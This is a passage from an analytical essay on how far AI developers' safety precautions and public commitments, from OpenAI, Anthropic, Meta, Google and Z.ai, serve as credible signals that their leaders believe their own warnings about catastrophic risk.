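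This is why OpenAI's 25-day delay of gpt-oss is weak evidence, since almost any company could manage a delay that short. CSET sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the cost, and two of its categories fit the precautions around open models. Money spent on testing, such as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, is a sunk cost because it is gone whatever happens next. A public promise ties the company's hands, because breaking it should damage the company's reputation.

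A promise doesn't constrain a company if outsiders can't tell when the company has broken it. Z.ai's risk thresholds have this problem because they are apparently unpublished. Breaking even a clear promise may have few consequences. Steven Adler, quoted by thezvi, credited OpenAI for the gpt-oss tests but recalled that the company had once committed to testing all its frontier models as rigorously. He said OpenAI did not do that testing, and quietly removed the commitment a few weeks after he pointed this out.

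*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further problems. The paper is about whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but both problems also apply to companies. The first is that the stakes can grow. A sacrifice that looks impressive today may be trivial beside what a country or company could gain later, so an insincere one can behave well and wait. A company that forgoes the month of attention a free model would bring has not shown that it would give up a product worth tens of billions of dollars.

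The other problem is that the people who make a developer's decisions can change. Amodei and Jack Clark helped OpenAI explain its caution over GPT-2 in 2019, and both now work at Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who worried in 2016 about giving dangerous science away, has also left OpenAI. Their conduct is poor evidence of what the people who run OpenAI now believe.

Signals also become less informative over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company can fake a sign of good intentions, and how the sign's meaning changes once companies have an incentive to display it. Fine-tuning a model for harm before publishing it was informative in 2025 partly because no other frontier developer had reported doing it. If regulators begin to require it, developers that don't believe in catastrophic risk will do it too.

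### Decisions outsiders never see

The likelihood ratio depends on how often leaders who believe their warnings, and leaders who don't, publish a model's weights when they have the chance. Outsiders see which models a company publishes, but they seldom learn which others it considered publishing. For example, OpenAI kept o3 closed, and outsiders can't tell whether its leaders considered publishing the weights and decided the danger was too great, or whether nobody suggested it because o3 was making money. The first would be good evidence that they believe their warnings, and the second would be no evidence of it.

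Companies choose which decisions to release or withhold models they announce, and they have reason to publicise the ones they made for safety and keep quiet about the ones they made for money. Anthropic announced that it was holding back Claude Mythos Preview and published a 244-page report on the model, as CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes. Altman's 2022 plan to publish a model before Stability AI did became public only because of a lawsuit. The public record therefore probably makes companies look more careful than they are, though it can also omit real caution if a leader rejects a risky release and never mentions it.

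### Convenient beliefs

Many people are somewhere between believing the warning and disbelieving it, and their beliefs can drift towards what suits them. A leader may sincerely expect AI to be catastrophic and also sincerely believe that this particular model is safe, that a rival would release one anyway, or that the company can handle the danger. Häggström gives similar reasons, along with ordinary market pressure, for why the companies carry on. None of these reasons requires anyone to lie, and all of them support what the company wants to do.

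Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $183 billion and had dropped it by the time it was worth $380 billion. Tech Trenches suspects that the company blamed its rivals when it dropped a promise it no longer wanted to keep, but declines to call the warnings marketing, because "intentions are the one thing a timeline cannot show you".

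A timeline can at least show whether a leader's view of the danger changes when the company's interests change. Zuckerberg became more cautious about open weights just as Meta was preparing to charge for its models. Hassabis warned about open AI in 2016 and still does, although Google now publishes Gemma. That consistency is evidence that he means it, but it doesn't show that his judgement of Gemma is unbiased. Google profits from Gemma, and he has never had to decide whether to support an open Google release that he thought was dangerous.
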